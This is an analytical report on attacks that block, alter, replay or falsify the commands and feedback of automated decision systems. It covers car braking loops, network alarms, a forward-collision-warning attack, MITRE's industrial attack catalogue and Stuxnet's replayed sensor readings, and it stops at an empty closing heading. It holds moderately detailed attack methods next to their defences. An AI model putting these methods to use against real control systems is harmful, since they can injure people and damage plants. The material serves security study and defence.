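# Man-in-the-middle attacks on the outputs and feedback of automated decision systems

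## What does it mean to attack a model's output instead of the model?

In an automated decision system, a model uses sensor data to make a decision, which is sent to an alarm or a machine that carries it out. Such systems brake cars, watch company networks for intruders and suggest diagnoses to hospital doctors. An attacker can target the model, for instance by doctoring the pictures it receives or corrupting the data it learns from. Attacking the output means leaving the model alone and blocking, changing or replacing its decision on the way to the machine. In a related attack, the attacker falsifies the feedback, which is the report sent back about what the machine did. In information security, someone who sits between two communicating parts and tampers with their messages is called a man in the middle, and many attacks on outputs and feedback fit that description.

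### One car and one stop sign

*Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Herpig, 2019), a policy analysis for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, describes a car whose model has the single task of recognising stop signs. A camera photographs the road and passes the image to the model. If the model classifies the image as a stop sign, it sends a signal to the brakes. A speed sensor then measures how the car is slowing down, and the model uses these readings to adjust the braking until the car stops in the right place.

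This cycle, from sensor to model to machine and back, is the decision loop. The signal to the brakes is a command, such as "brake at 6 m/s²". The brakes are the actuator, the part that turns a command into physical action. The speed reports are feedback, data about what happened after the decision.

Control engineers usually write *u* for a command and *y* for a measurement. An attacker in the loop can make the message that arrives differ from the message that left, so each letter needs a partner:

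- *u* is the command the model sends, and *u′* is the command the actuator receives.
- *y* is the measurement the sensor takes, and *y′* is the measurement the model receives.

In a healthy loop, *u′* = *u* and *y′* = *y*. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without authority, and an attacker breaks it by making either pair differ. For example, the model might send "brake at 6 m/s²" while the brakes receive "brake at 2 m/s²" or nothing. Alternatively, the car might still be travelling at 50 km/h while the model receives a reading of 30 km/h.

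An attacker can also do harm by changing when a message arrives. In a replay, the attacker records the speed readings from an ordinary stop and sends them again later. The readings are genuine but lack freshness, because they no longer describe the car's current state. A delayed command does harm in the same way, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in each second of delay.

We can write the model as a function *f*, so that *u* = *f*(*y′*), where *y′* is everything the model receives, including camera images. The model has no access to *y*, and the brakes receive only *u′*, not *u*.

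Production cars contain more elaborate versions of this loop. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. Forward collision warning (FCW) warns the driver that a collision is likely and leaves the braking to them. The control units of most cars exchange messages over a CAN bus, a shared set of wires.

### Three ways to spoil an output

Herpig examines what an attacker could do at each stage of a machine-learning system's life, from the collection of training data to its use in the world. Output is the last stage, where the model's decision becomes an action. The action may stay inside one organisation's computers, as when a detection system sends an alarm to the security operations centre, the team that watches a network for attacks, or it may be physical, such as braking. The access an attacker needs depends on where the action takes place.

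In one of Herpig's three examples, the attacker suppresses an alarm before the security staff see it, so *u* is "alarm" and *u′* is empty. In another, the attacker disables the brakes. The command may arrive intact, with *u′* = *u*, but the car still doesn't slow down because the actuator is damaged. Unaltered feedback would at least reveal the problem, since the speed readings would stay high.

In the remaining example, the attacker removes that safeguard by making a brake that isn't working report deceleration. The model receives confirmation that the vehicle is stopping when it isn't, so nothing prompts it to brake harder, try another brake or warn the driver. This looks like the most serious of the three, because the loop would otherwise use feedback to correct itself.

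Herpig writes that this closely resembles the classical man-in-the-middle attack, but he makes the comparison in one sentence and doesn't develop it. The disabled brake example fits it poorly, because the attacker doesn't have to interfere with any message.

In his other scenario, which involves no mechanical equipment, a company installs a model that learns what normal traffic on its network looks like. It learns, for example, that 80% of the machines are on before nine on weekdays, and that half of them visit a popular news site between one and two in the afternoon. At four one Saturday morning, every machine switches on almost at once and starts sending large amounts of data to the internet. The model flags this as highly irregular and triggers text messages to the security staff.

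An attacker who foresaw this could secretly retrain the model by switching on a few more computers each Saturday until it treated the pattern as normal. That takes patience and some knowledge of how the model learns. The attacker could also disable the system that sends the text messages. The model would then detect the theft correctly, but nobody would receive the alert. The messaging system need not contain any machine learning, and a security review that covered only the model would miss this weakness.

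Herpig does not expect such attacks to bring down a whole system very often. The targeted parts normally belong to a larger set of redundant safety features, so losing one makes the system less robust without disabling it. This protection depends on the backups using separate paths, since two alarms sent through the same messaging system will fail together. Herpig calls his scenarios very simplistic, and he cites no experiment or incident for the three output examples, although he cites plenty for attacks on inputs.

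### The same risk under other names

Three months later, a group of security engineers at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) made much the same point. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) divided a generic machine-learning system into nine components, looked for design risks in each, and found 78 risks. They ranked "output integrity" tenth in their top ten. They describe an attacker who tampers directly with the output stream, and they expect attackers to do this most often by getting between the stream and its receiver.

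A separate entry in their list deals with systems whose components are in different places, especially across the internet. An attacker in the middle can alter the data going to and from a remote model, so this entry covers both *y′* and *u′* in the notation above. In January 2024 BIML published a second analysis, which adapts the 78 risks to large language models.

Besides listing the risks, the 2020 document by McGraw and colleagues sorts known attacks on machine learning into six categories, according to whether the attacker manipulates or extracts the training data, the inputs or the model. Oddly, it has no category for manipulating the output, likely because McGraw and colleagues mostly set aside attacks on the infrastructure around a model, which is where an output attack takes place.

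The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a largely volunteer community that publishes free guidance on software security, calls this kind of attack an "Output Integrity Attack". OWASP (2023) included it as ML09:2023 in a draft list of the ten main security issues in machine learning. In its example, a hospital uses a model to diagnose diseases, and an attacker gains access to the model's output and alters the diagnoses. Patients then receive the wrong treatment, which in the worst case is fatal. OWASP attributes the weakness to missing authentication, poor checking of inputs and outputs, and too little logging.

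In the hospital example, the attacker changed only what the doctors read, and the model's diagnoses may all have been correct. OWASP blurs this distinction by describing the attacker as changing the model's behaviour and making the model give incorrect diagnoses.

The draft also rates output integrity attacks 5 for exploitability ("easy") and 3 for detectability ("moderate"), while corrupting the training data gets 3 for exploitability and 2 for detectability ("difficult"). That ordering is plausible, but OWASP notes that each score reflects only the sample scenario beside it, so the scores are judgements and shouldn't carry much weight.

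OWASP's other guidance treats the matter as ordinary computer security. *Runtime conventional security threats* gives the man-in-the-middle attack as an example of a threat to a running model's inputs and outputs, and recommends conventional security controls. The research organisation RAND similarly includes encrypting data in transit and keeping logs that reveal tampering in its tables of controls against ML09.

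One argument against treating output attacks as part of AI security is that they exploit nothing peculiar to machine learning. An attacker who can rewrite a brake command could do so whether a neural network or a simple rule had issued it. Herpig includes them because of their consequences. Automated systems act quickly, and one system's output is often another's input, so a single false message can set off a chain of decisions before any person looks at it. Both points seem right. The method of attack is conventional, but its effects depend on how much people have delegated to the model.

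### A correct model and a wrong outcome

The two best-known attacks on machine learning both cause the model itself to produce wrong outputs. An adversarial example is an input crafted to cause such an error. OWASP's *Threats through use* calls the general practice evasion, which it defines as fooling models with deceptive input data. The standard example is a stop sign altered so that a model classifies it as a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns incorrect patterns, which then cause errors when it is used.

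In the loop's notation, an attacker using an adversarial example chooses a *y* for which the unchanged *f* gives a bad answer. Poisoning changes *f*, while an attack on the command changes neither *f* nor *y*.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | The model's answer | What happens at the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The stop sign, and so the image *y* | Wrong | They carry out the wrong answer faithfully |
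| Data poisoning | The training data, and so *f* | Wrong on the inputs the attacker cares about | They carry out the wrong answer faithfully |
| Changed command | *u′* | Right | They carry out something else |
| False feedback | *y′* | Right for the data received, wrong for the actual car | They carry out a command that doesn't suit the car's real speed |

A better model does not protect against a changed command. OWASP recommends defending against adversarial examples by training the model on them. This may make *f* more reliable, but it does not affect whether *u′* equals *u*. A model that recognised every stop sign would be as exposed as a mediocre one, and a test of its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

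The attacks also require different knowledge and can affect different numbers of cars. Herpig points out that attackers who craft deceptive inputs do better the more they know about the model. An attacker who replaces a command needs to know what the messages mean and how to get access to the path they travel on, but does not need to know anything about the model. Corrupting the training data or the model at the manufacturer may create a weakness in every car that uses the model, while tampering with the messages inside one car affects only that car, unless many cars depend on a shared service that the attacker can also get into.

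If a system keeps learning while in use, false feedback can mislead the current decision and also change the model by becoming training data. OWASP lists the second effect separately, as "model skewing", and gives the example of a loan applicant who feeds a bank's system false records of past approvals. The bank updates its training data with these records, which improves the applicant's chances of getting a loan. If a braking model doesn't learn on the road, false speed readings can ruin a stop, but they don't change *f*.

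### Why a tampered output is hard to notice

Anyone can tell that something is wrong when a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating in a room that is already at 25, because they know what it should have done. Few people can work out what a neural network should have done, and McGraw and colleagues argue that this opacity helps the attacker. People tend to use a model's output without checking it, so an altered output passes for a real one. The researchers also argue that overconfidence makes this worse, because once a larger system treats the model's answers as reliable data, its users look less closely and are less likely to detect an attack.

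Noticing a bad output isn't enough to identify its cause. Herpig observes that a model can work exactly as its training shaped it and still be wrong, for example because the training data were biased, and that it may be difficult to tell such an error from an attacker's work. If a car drives straight through a stop sign, the model may have missed the sign, someone may have tampered with the sign, someone may have changed the model's command, or the brakes may have failed. A witness would see the same thing in all four cases. Since models do make strange mistakes, investigators may well blame the model without looking further.

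This is reasoning about how people behave, which neither Herpig nor McGraw and colleagues measured. It is surely stronger in some cases than in others. A false diagnosis might go unnoticed for weeks, whereas people notice at once when a car fails to brake, though too late to help.

Opacity is an obstacle only to someone who has nothing but the output to go on. Anyone with a trustworthy record of *u* can compare it with *u′* without understanding how the model reached its decision. Tamper-evident logs, which both OWASP and RAND recommend, make this comparison possible if the attacker could not alter the command before it was logged. Feedback is harder to check this way, because it requires comparing *y* with *y′*, and the only record of *y* may be the message that the attacker changed.

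## How closely does this match a man-in-the-middle attack in information security?

In the classical man-in-the-middle (MITM) attack, two parties exchange messages over a line that a third party controls. A decision loop has the same layout. In a car, for example, the model is at one end, the brakes are at the other, and the wiring is in between. Whether an attack on that loop counts as a MITM attack depends partly on the definition. The most precise account of the attacker is more than forty years old, but the term "MITM attack" has several meanings, as Richardson and Hoyland (2024) note in a draft on terminology for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

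### The attacker of Dolev and Yao

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) distinguishes a passive eavesdropper, who taps the line and tries to decipher the messages, from an active "saboteur", who can also impersonate users and alter or replay messages. Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for a user but only that user can decrypt it, usually defeats the eavesdropper, but the saboteur can sometimes get around it without breaking the encryption.

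In their first example, user A sends a secret *M* to user B, and B confirms by sending it back. Each message consists of the sender's name, an encrypted text and the receiver's name. If E_B(*M*) stands for *M* encrypted for B, a saboteur Z can learn the secret as follows:

1. A sends (A, E_B(*M*), B), and Z intercepts it.
2. Z swaps the sender's name and sends B the message (Z, E_B(*M*), B).
3. B follows the rules and confirms to the apparent sender with (B, E_Z(*M*), Z).
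4. Z decrypts this text, which B has encrypted for Z, and reads *M*.

Dolev and Yao prove that the exchange becomes secure if each sender puts their name inside the encrypted text. Adding an extra layer of encryption to *M* makes this repaired version breakable again. Encryption kept *M* unreadable on the line in every case, but in the first example B had no proof of who had sent it.

The saboteur in their model, Z, can obtain any message on the network, and can start a conversation with any user or be the receiver in one. Z can also block a message and put another in its place, but can't break the encryption or tamper with the public directory of keys. According to the textbook *The Modelling and Analysis of Security Protocols*, nearly all later work in the field has used this intruder, who can delete, replay, fake and redirect messages within the limits that cryptography sets.

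### Five moves and what they break

Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property each one breaks. Herpig uses the standard three, which are confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (nobody has altered the data) and availability (the data are there when someone needs them). A decision loop also needs proof of origin and freshness. Proof of origin, which B lacked, lets a receiver tell who sent a message. Freshness means that the message isn't a replay of an earlier one. It is a separate property because a replayed message is unaltered, so it passes an integrity test, and it may also pass an origin test because the right party did once send it.

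The American non-profit MITRE has catalogued similar moves in attacks on power grids, waterworks and other industrial plants. Its catalogue, ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems, is a curated knowledge base of how attackers behave (MITRE, 2020). The October 2026 edition contains 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The table below lists each move's effect on an alarm and on a car's brakes, and the closest entries in the catalogue.

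| Move | Property broken | Alarm | Braking | Closest ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Confidentiality | A data thief reads the alert and learns that the model has noticed the theft | An attacker records brake commands and works out what they mean | Network Sniffing |
| Block | Availability | The alert never reaches the security staff | "Brake at 6 m/s²" never reaches the brakes | Block Operational Technology Message; Alarm Suppression |
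| Change | Integrity | "Urgent" becomes "routine" | "Brake at 6 m/s²" becomes "brake at 2 m/s²" | Modify Parameter |
| Invent | Proof of origin | The staff receive an alert that the model never sent | The brakes receive a command to stop on an empty road | Unauthorized Message |
| Replay | Freshness | Yesterday's "all clear" arrives during today's theft | Speed readings from an earlier stop arrive while the car is still going fast | No entry of its own |

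Reading messages is probably the least harmful thing an attacker can do in a braking loop, because a car's brake lights already show everyone behind it that it is braking. Reading matters mostly as preparation, because an attacker has to record a message before replaying it.

Altering a decision system's outputs or feedback departs further from the classical attack than it may seem. Dolev and Yao assume that the saboteur wants to discover the secret message *M*, and they call a protocol insecure if that can happen. They mention other kinds of sabotage but leave those to other work. Under their definition, someone who turned "brake" into "don't brake" without learning any secret would not have shown the protocol to be insecure.

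### What attackers have done in industry

Industrial engineers had made much the same comparison as Herpig. MITRE's *Adversary-in-the-Middle* (2020) describes an attacker who can block, log, modify or inject traffic, powers close to the saboteur's. The entry lists four attacks this position allows: blocking a report, faking a report, changing a parameter and sending an unauthorised command. These attacks may appear under two sets of names, because MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that "Spoof Reporting Message" and "Unauthorized Command Message" became sub-techniques of a new entry, "Unauthorized Message".

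Two further entries describe the results of attacks. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers false information that reaches operators or controllers while the physical process is in a different state, so that *y′* differs from *y*. An operator who trusts this information may then issue commands that damage the plant. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) covers interference with the process itself, which includes cases where *u′* differs from *u*. It lists man-in-the-middle as one of three methods. Another is changing a controller's target value, which needn't involve interception.

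The recorded cases fit the classical attack less well than the definitions do. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) lists eight campaigns, groups and pieces of malware in its section on commands. MITRE does not describe anyone in these cases intercepting a genuine command and altering it in transit. The attackers mostly sent their own commands, often from a machine or program that the equipment already trusted. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, for instance, attackers took over operators' workstations and used them to send commands to substations. In a 2026 campaign against water systems, attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software.

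The same entry mentions a false alarm in Dallas, where attackers sent commands that set off tornado sirens across the city when there was no tornado. The attackers only had to make the sirens accept a message. They did not need to be between the sirens and a legitimate sender, because there was no real command to intercept.

Attackers also blocked commands in Ukraine in 2015. MITRE's *Block Operational Technology Message* (2026) describes how they loaded malicious firmware, the software built into a device, onto the converters that carried commands to the equipment. The converters stopped working, so commands could no longer get through. This comes closer to an attack on the line, although the attackers disabled the line instead of secretly changing the messages on it.

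In MITRE's own examples of the middle position, one attacker redirected traffic to capture login codes, and a piece of malicious software intercepted web requests, which it could inspect and alter. MITRE files the technique under "Collection", its heading for gathering information. We can't tell from short case summaries how rarely attackers edit commands, and the catalogue omits undiscovered incidents. But the summaries suggest that an attacker with enough access to rewrite commands often has an easier option.

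### Attacks that leave every message intact

In the classical model, the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers, but nobody has compromised the computers themselves. Rescorla and Korver (2003) set out this assumption for the internet in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, and Arkko (2019) quotes it in *Internet Threat Model*. Rescorla and Korver considered protection extraordinarily difficult once one of the computers had been compromised, though a good design could limit the damage.

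We can call an attack on the messages between two parts of a decision loop a channel attack. In an endpoint attack, the attacker tampers with a part that sends or receives the messages. In a physical attack, the attacker manipulates what the sensor measures, without tampering with the messages or the parts.

Herpig's example of a disabled brake is an endpoint attack. The command passes every test of integrity, origin and freshness, so inspecting the command would not reveal the problem.

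Herpig's suppressed alarm could be an attack on the channel or on an endpoint, depending on how the attacker does it. MITRE's *Alarm Suppression* (2020) includes endpoint methods such as altering the display that should show an alarm, or fixing a value in a device's memory so that the alarm never triggers. MITRE's *Modify Alarm Settings* covers changes to the settings that determine which events get reported. If these changes stop the system from generating a message, there is nothing to intercept.

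A physical attack can be as simple as holding a hot cup of tea next to a thermostat. The thermostat correctly measures the air around it, the reading arrives unchanged, and the heating stays off in a cold room. In the notation, *y′* = *y* and *u′* = *u*, but *y* no longer reflects the room's temperature.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, report several attacks of this kind on cars. In one experiment, researchers used a mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed limit sign, and a model read it as 80. Other researchers used electronic displays to show fake pedestrians and signs, which can make a car brake hard for no reason. Gupta and Passerone list eight ways to attack a car's vision system and separate man-in-the-middle attacks from such deceptive inputs, which seems right.

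*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on attackers who manipulate a vehicle's surroundings to make the entire vehicle fail, not just its model. The review began with 9,748 search results and kept 21 papers. These attacks don't require the attacker to intercept or alter a message inside the car. They are also hard to guard against because, as Herpig points out, the defender can install security mechanisms inside the system but doesn't control the street outside.

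Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, proposed updating the classical threat model to include endpoints that are compromised, malicious or at odds with their users' interests. The updated model would cover the disabled brake, but disabling the brake still wouldn't be a man-in-the-middle attack, because no attacker sits between the endpoints.

### Time, damage and physics

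Even when the attacker does work on the messages, a braking loop differs from a conversation between A and B.

Dolev and Yao's model has no clock. Some of their attacks require Z to wait until A happens to start a conversation. This may never occur, but they still count the protocol as insecure because they are interested in the worst case. A car can't wait indefinitely for a braking command. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 16 metres. If an attacker delays the command by a time *t*, the car travels an extra distance *d* = *vt* at its original speed *v* before it starts to slow down. It then passes the point where it should have stopped at a speed of √(2*ad*), where *a* is the deceleration.

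With a delay of 100 milliseconds, that speed is about 15 km/h. With a delay of half a second, it is about 33 km/h, which is fast enough to injure a pedestrian. In both cases the command arrives unaltered. The attacker also has a deadline, since rewriting a command in transit has to be quick enough that the delay doesn't reveal the attack.

The damage may also be permanent. MITRE describes a student in the Polish city of Lodz who recorded genuine tram control signals and replayed them with a remote control. Four trams derailed, and the resulting emergency stops injured twelve people. Unlike a forged bank transfer, which the bank can often reverse, a derailment can't be undone. Attacks on information can also cause permanent harm, such as by leaking a secret. But the usual response to a forged message is to discard it and ask for another, and in a loop this only helps if it happens before the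 actuator moves.

B knows only what the messages contain, but a braking system can also look for tampering by checking how much the car slows down. If the brakes apply 6 m/s² for half a second, a car that was doing 50 km/h should slow to about 39 km/h. If an attacker has changed the command to 2 m/s², the car will still be doing about 46 km/h. A speed sensor that the attacker hasn't tampered with will show the difference, although ice or worn brakes could produce the same reading.

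To detect blocked commands, MITRE suggests looking for commands that don't change the equipment within the normal response time, while the device still answers other traffic. To detect false reports, MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) suggests comparing the reported value with an independent measurement and checking whether the sender's hardware address matches the registered device. MITRE's entries give no figures for how well these checks work. For manipulation of control in general, MITRE states that no standard detection method exists.

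A vehicle's physical limits can also reduce the effect of an attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite a study in which some attacks caused errors in a vehicle's model without making the vehicle fail, largely because the attacks didn't account for physical properties such as limits on acceleration and steering. That study concerned deceptive inputs, but the vehicle's mass also limits how quickly a false command can change its motion. If the brakes miss a command for 20 milliseconds, a car that should be slowing at 6 m/s² ends up only 0.12 m/s too fast. An attacker will usually have to interfere for longer, which makes the attack easier to detect with the checks.

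### How much of the resemblance survives

Herpig's comparison immediately follows his three examples and begins with "This", which could refer to all three or only to the last, the dead brake that reports deceleration. If he means all three, he is wrong about the disabled brake. If he means only the last, he is right provided that the attacker rewrites the brake's report on its way to the model. His wording doesn't settle whether that happens. He introduces the example as manipulating data sent back to the model, but then writes of forcing the brake itself to send the false report, which would be an endpoint attack.

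The model receives the same *y′* in both versions, so its input doesn't show which one occurred. The difference matters for defending the car. An authentication tag, a short code that shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it, would expose a report that someone had rewritten in transit, but not a false report that the brake's own controller had tagged.

The comparison describes well where an attacker can intercept a message and what they can do to it there, which justifies borrowing the protections that security engineers have developed for communication channels. It is a poor guide to what the attacker wants, how much time anyone has and how much damage a message can do. Checking only that every message arrived intact would not reveal that a car's brakes don't work.

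## How can an alarm be kept from the people who need it?

When an attacker suppresses an alarm, the people who should have received it have no message to check. To them, it looks like an ordinary day with no alarms, which is what they hope for, so few of them investigate. A changed brake command, by contrast, has a physical effect that someone can measure.

An attacker can remove an alarm on its way to the staff, as in Herpig's example of the network alert. They can also falsify the measurements the alarm system receives, so that it never raises an alarm. Falsified measurements are harder to deal with because there is no missing message to detect.

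### What a silent day proves

If a detection system raises three alarms a day on average, and the alarms occur independently, the number of alarms in a day follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of a day with no alarms is e^(−λ), where λ is the daily average. For λ = 3 this is about 5%, so the staff can expect around 18 silent days a year even without an attacker.

To see how little one silent day proves, suppose the staff think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has cut the alarm line. A cut line always produces a silent day, while an intact line produces one 5% of the time. After one silent day, the probability of a cut line is

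0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%.

After one silent day, an attack is about 20 times as likely as before, but an innocent explanation is still far more probable. The probability of an attack rises to about 29% after two silent days in a row and about 89% after three, but a data thief could have finished long before then.

Rarer alarms make the problem worse. A system that averages one alarm a month has a 79% chance of raising none in a given week, and staff would have to wait 90 days for a silence as unlikely as one silent day in the first example, which averages three alarms a day. Real alarms also tend to come in bursts, because one fault can set off several. If the alarms in the first example always arrived in groups of three, averaging one group a day, 37% of days would be silent.

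These figures all assume that the attacker blocks everything. An attacker who removes only the alarm that their own theft triggered leaves the usual three a day in place. The staff then see the same pattern of alarms as on a day without a theft, so no statistical test on the number of alarms can distinguish the two days. Intruders on company networks sometimes block the reports that security software sends to the people monitoring it.

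One partial defense is to rely less on people receiving the alarm. Herpig mentions a model that shuts down a network's internet access to contain a data leak. This could stop the leak even if the alarm never reached anyone, although the attacker could try to block the shutdown command too.

### "Still alive" messages and numbered alarms

The usual remedy for a cut line is to have the detection system send a short "still alive" message at a fixed interval, such as once a minute. If an attacker cuts the line, the next message doesn't arrive, and the receiver can raise its own alarm within one interval, instead of staff becoming suspicious only after several days.

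Networks also lose messages by accident, which limits how strict the receiver can be. If the system sends one message every second and the network loses one in 10,000, a receiver that warns of every missing message will raise about nine false warnings a day, and the staff will soon learn to ignore them. Waiting for three missed messages in a row almost eliminates false warnings if the losses are independent, but it lets an attacker block messages for about three seconds unnoticed. That delay hardly matters when the alarm is for data theft, but a braking system needs messages at much shorter intervals.

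A "still alive" message shows only that messages of that kind are getting through, because an attacker who can tell them from alarms can pass them on and drop the alarms. To expose this, the sender can number all its messages in a single sequence, alarms and routine messages alike. A receiver that gets messages 41, 42 and 44 knows that 43 is missing. The routine messages must share the numbering because the receiver can notice a gap only when the next numbered message arrives, and the next alarm might be hours away.

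Numbers alone aren't enough, since an attacker who can rewrite messages could change 44 to 43 and renumber everything after it. The sender therefore adds an authentication tag that covers both the number and the content. Without the secret key, the attacker can't make a valid tag for the renumbered message.

| What the attacker does | "Still alive" messages every minute | The same messages, numbered and authenticated |
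|---|---|---|
| Cuts the line | The receiver notices within a minute | The receiver notices within a minute |
| Removes one alarm | The receiver notices nothing | A gap in the numbers appears within a minute |
| Removes one alarm and renumbers the rest | The receiver notices nothing | The tags fail |
| Cuts the line and replays old "still alive" messages | The receiver notices nothing | The old numbers come round again |
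| Falsifies the measurements so that no alarm arises | The receiver notices nothing | The receiver notices nothing |

Staff can't tell from a gap what the missing message contained or whether an attacker or a faulty network removed it, but they do know to investigate. In the last case in the table, nothing prompts them to investigate, because the detection system is running normally and has sent everything it had to send.

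### A collision warning that comes half a second late

In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) showed how false measurements could delay a warning in a car. The system they attacked uses a camera and a radar to measure the distance and speed of the car in front, and shows the driver a green, yellow or red light, with red meaning that the driver must brake now.

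Single measurements are noisy, so the system doesn't use them directly. It combines them in a Kalman filter, a formula that keeps a running estimate of where the other car is and how it is moving. The filter repeats two steps:

1. From the last estimate of distance, velocity and acceleration, it predicts the current values.
2. It moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. In the simplest case, new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), where *K* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for noisier sensors.

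If the filter predicts a distance of 40 metres, the camera measures 42 and *K* is 0.25, the new estimate is 40.5 metres. One false measurement therefore has a limited effect, but each estimate builds on the previous one, so an attacker can push the estimate further with every frame. *K* depends only on how noisy the designers expect the sensors to be, not on the measurements, so an attacker who knows the filter's settings can work out in advance how far each false measurement will move the estimate.

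The light follows from the estimate. It is green if the car in front is keeping its distance or pulling away. If the gap is closing at a speed *v*, the light turns red once the distance falls to

*d** = 1.2*v* + *v*²/(0.8*g*),

where *g* is 9.8 m/s². The first term is the distance that the gap shrinks during a reaction time of 1.2 seconds. The second is the distance needed to lose the closing speed by braking at 0.4*g*, or about 3.9 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the light turns red at 24.8 metres. Above that distance it is yellow.

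Ma and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the filter's settings and could change the camera's measurements but not the radar's. After each new measurement, their attack program predicted the ones to come and calculated the smallest set of changes that would turn the light green for a chosen period without altering it beforehand. It applied only the first change, then repeated the calculation for the next frame. Engineers call this method model predictive control and normally use it to steer machines.

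The attack was tested in the driving simulator CARLA at 20 frames a second. A car travelling at 27 m/s (97 km/h) approached another travelling at 17 m/s. The attacker aimed to suppress the first ten red warnings, which lasted half a second in total.

| | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| First red warning | Frame 98 | Frame 108 |
| Driver starts to brake | Frame 122 | Frame 132 |
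| Distance to the car in front at that moment | 14.57 m | 9.58 m |
| Distance needed to avoid a crash | 12.76 m | 12.76 m |

The attack causes a collision with the other car, which the driver would otherwise avoid by less than two metres. Based on the figures, the closing speed at impact would be about 5 m/s (18 km/h) if the car in front keeps its speed.

The result depends heavily on how hard the driver brakes. A driver who braked at 6 m/s² would need only 8.3 metres and would avoid the crash despite the attack. A crash also requires a distracted driver, because anyone watching the road would see the car in front getting closer. So the experiment shows that the attack can remove the system's safety margin, but not how often a real driver would crash.

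The attack made large changes to the measurements, although Ma and colleagues describe it as stealthy. They required that the lights not change early and that each false value be physically possible, with a distance between 0 and 75 metres and a relative velocity of at most 30 m/s in either direction. They also tried capping how far the attacker could move any measurement. With a cap of 14 (in metres or metres per second), the attacker suppressed none of the ten warnings. A cap of 16 let the attacker suppress four, and a cap of 18 was needed to suppress all ten. The attack mainly changed velocity, and a change of 18 m/s makes a car that is getting closer at 10 m/s appear to be pulling away at 8 m/s. The radar still showed the car getting closer. A simple comparison of the two sensors would have revealed a large disagreement, but the simulated system just blended their readings.

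Preparation helped the attacker. One of the ten warnings got through when the attack could start only at the moment the first red warning was due, but none got through when the attacker had 1.25 seconds to prepare.

In a second test, the road ahead was clear, and the attacker tried to produce two seconds of false red warnings so that the driver would brake in front of a car seven metres behind. Without preparation, the first three false warnings failed, and there would have been no collision. With 1.25 seconds of preparation, only the first failed, and the car behind would have hit the braking car if the driver behind was distracted too.

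The neural network YOLOv2 found the vehicles in the camera images. The attacker left the network unchanged and altered the measurements derived from its output before they reached the filter. The filter and the warning rule are fixed formulas. Ma and colleagues didn't show how an attacker would access these measurements in a real car. They suggest that future work could use adversarial examples to produce the same false measurements from outside the car.

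### Two attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of operators seeing normal readings during an attack. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an analysis of the code and the plant by a specialist in industrial control systems, shows that the usual account of Stuxnet mixes up two different attacks. In that account, the software played recorded readings to the operators while it changed the speed of the centrifuges.

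The earlier attack, in a version of the code that someone uploaded to a virus-scanning site in 2007, worked on gas pressure. Iran's centrifuges were fragile, so the plant had a protection system with valves to isolate a failing centrifuge and exhaust valves to release excess pressure. Stuxnet infected the industrial computers that controlled these valves, each of which served up to 984 centrifuges. It then worked as follows:

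1. It placed itself between the controller's electrical connections and its legitimate program. At first it passed all the signals on unchanged.
2. When conditions in the plant were right, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings.
3. It played this recording in a loop to the legitimate program, so the control room's screens and any automatic alarms received normal values.
4. It closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out, and the pressure rose. The legitimate program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect.
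5. It kept the exhaust valves shut, which Langner thinks it did by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure counted as normal.

Langner calls this a man-in-the-middle scenario, and in this report's notation the attacker controlled both *y′* and *u′*. But the interception happened inside a single controller rather than on a line between two machines, so the controller could have sent correctly numbered and authenticated "still alive" messages to the control room throughout.

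The later attack, from 2009, was much cruder. It raised the speed of the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up to speed, which took 50 minutes. During this attack, Stuxnet suspended the legitimate program without recording or replaying anything. That program normally updated the speed values in the controller's memory, so any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last values from before the attack.

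Frozen values were enough because a centrifuge's speed is supposed to stay constant. Pressure varies, so a frozen pressure reading might have made someone suspicious, which is probably why the earlier attack needed a recording. Langner notes that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the speed change if they had taken off their ear protection.

The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of 164 centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that something else could have caused the plant's troubles in 2009.

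The plant's normal failure rate also helped to hide the attack. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put that rate at up to 10% of centrifuges a year, or up to about two a week among 984 centrifuges. The operators were used to seeing broken centrifuges on their screens. Langner believes that the designers of the pressure attack avoided destroying hundreds at once because that would have led to an investigation. They seem to have wanted the centrifuges to wear out early, so that each failure would look routine.

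Stuxnet deceived people and conventional control software. Langner's analysis mentions no learned model at the plant.

### Cold water that measured hot

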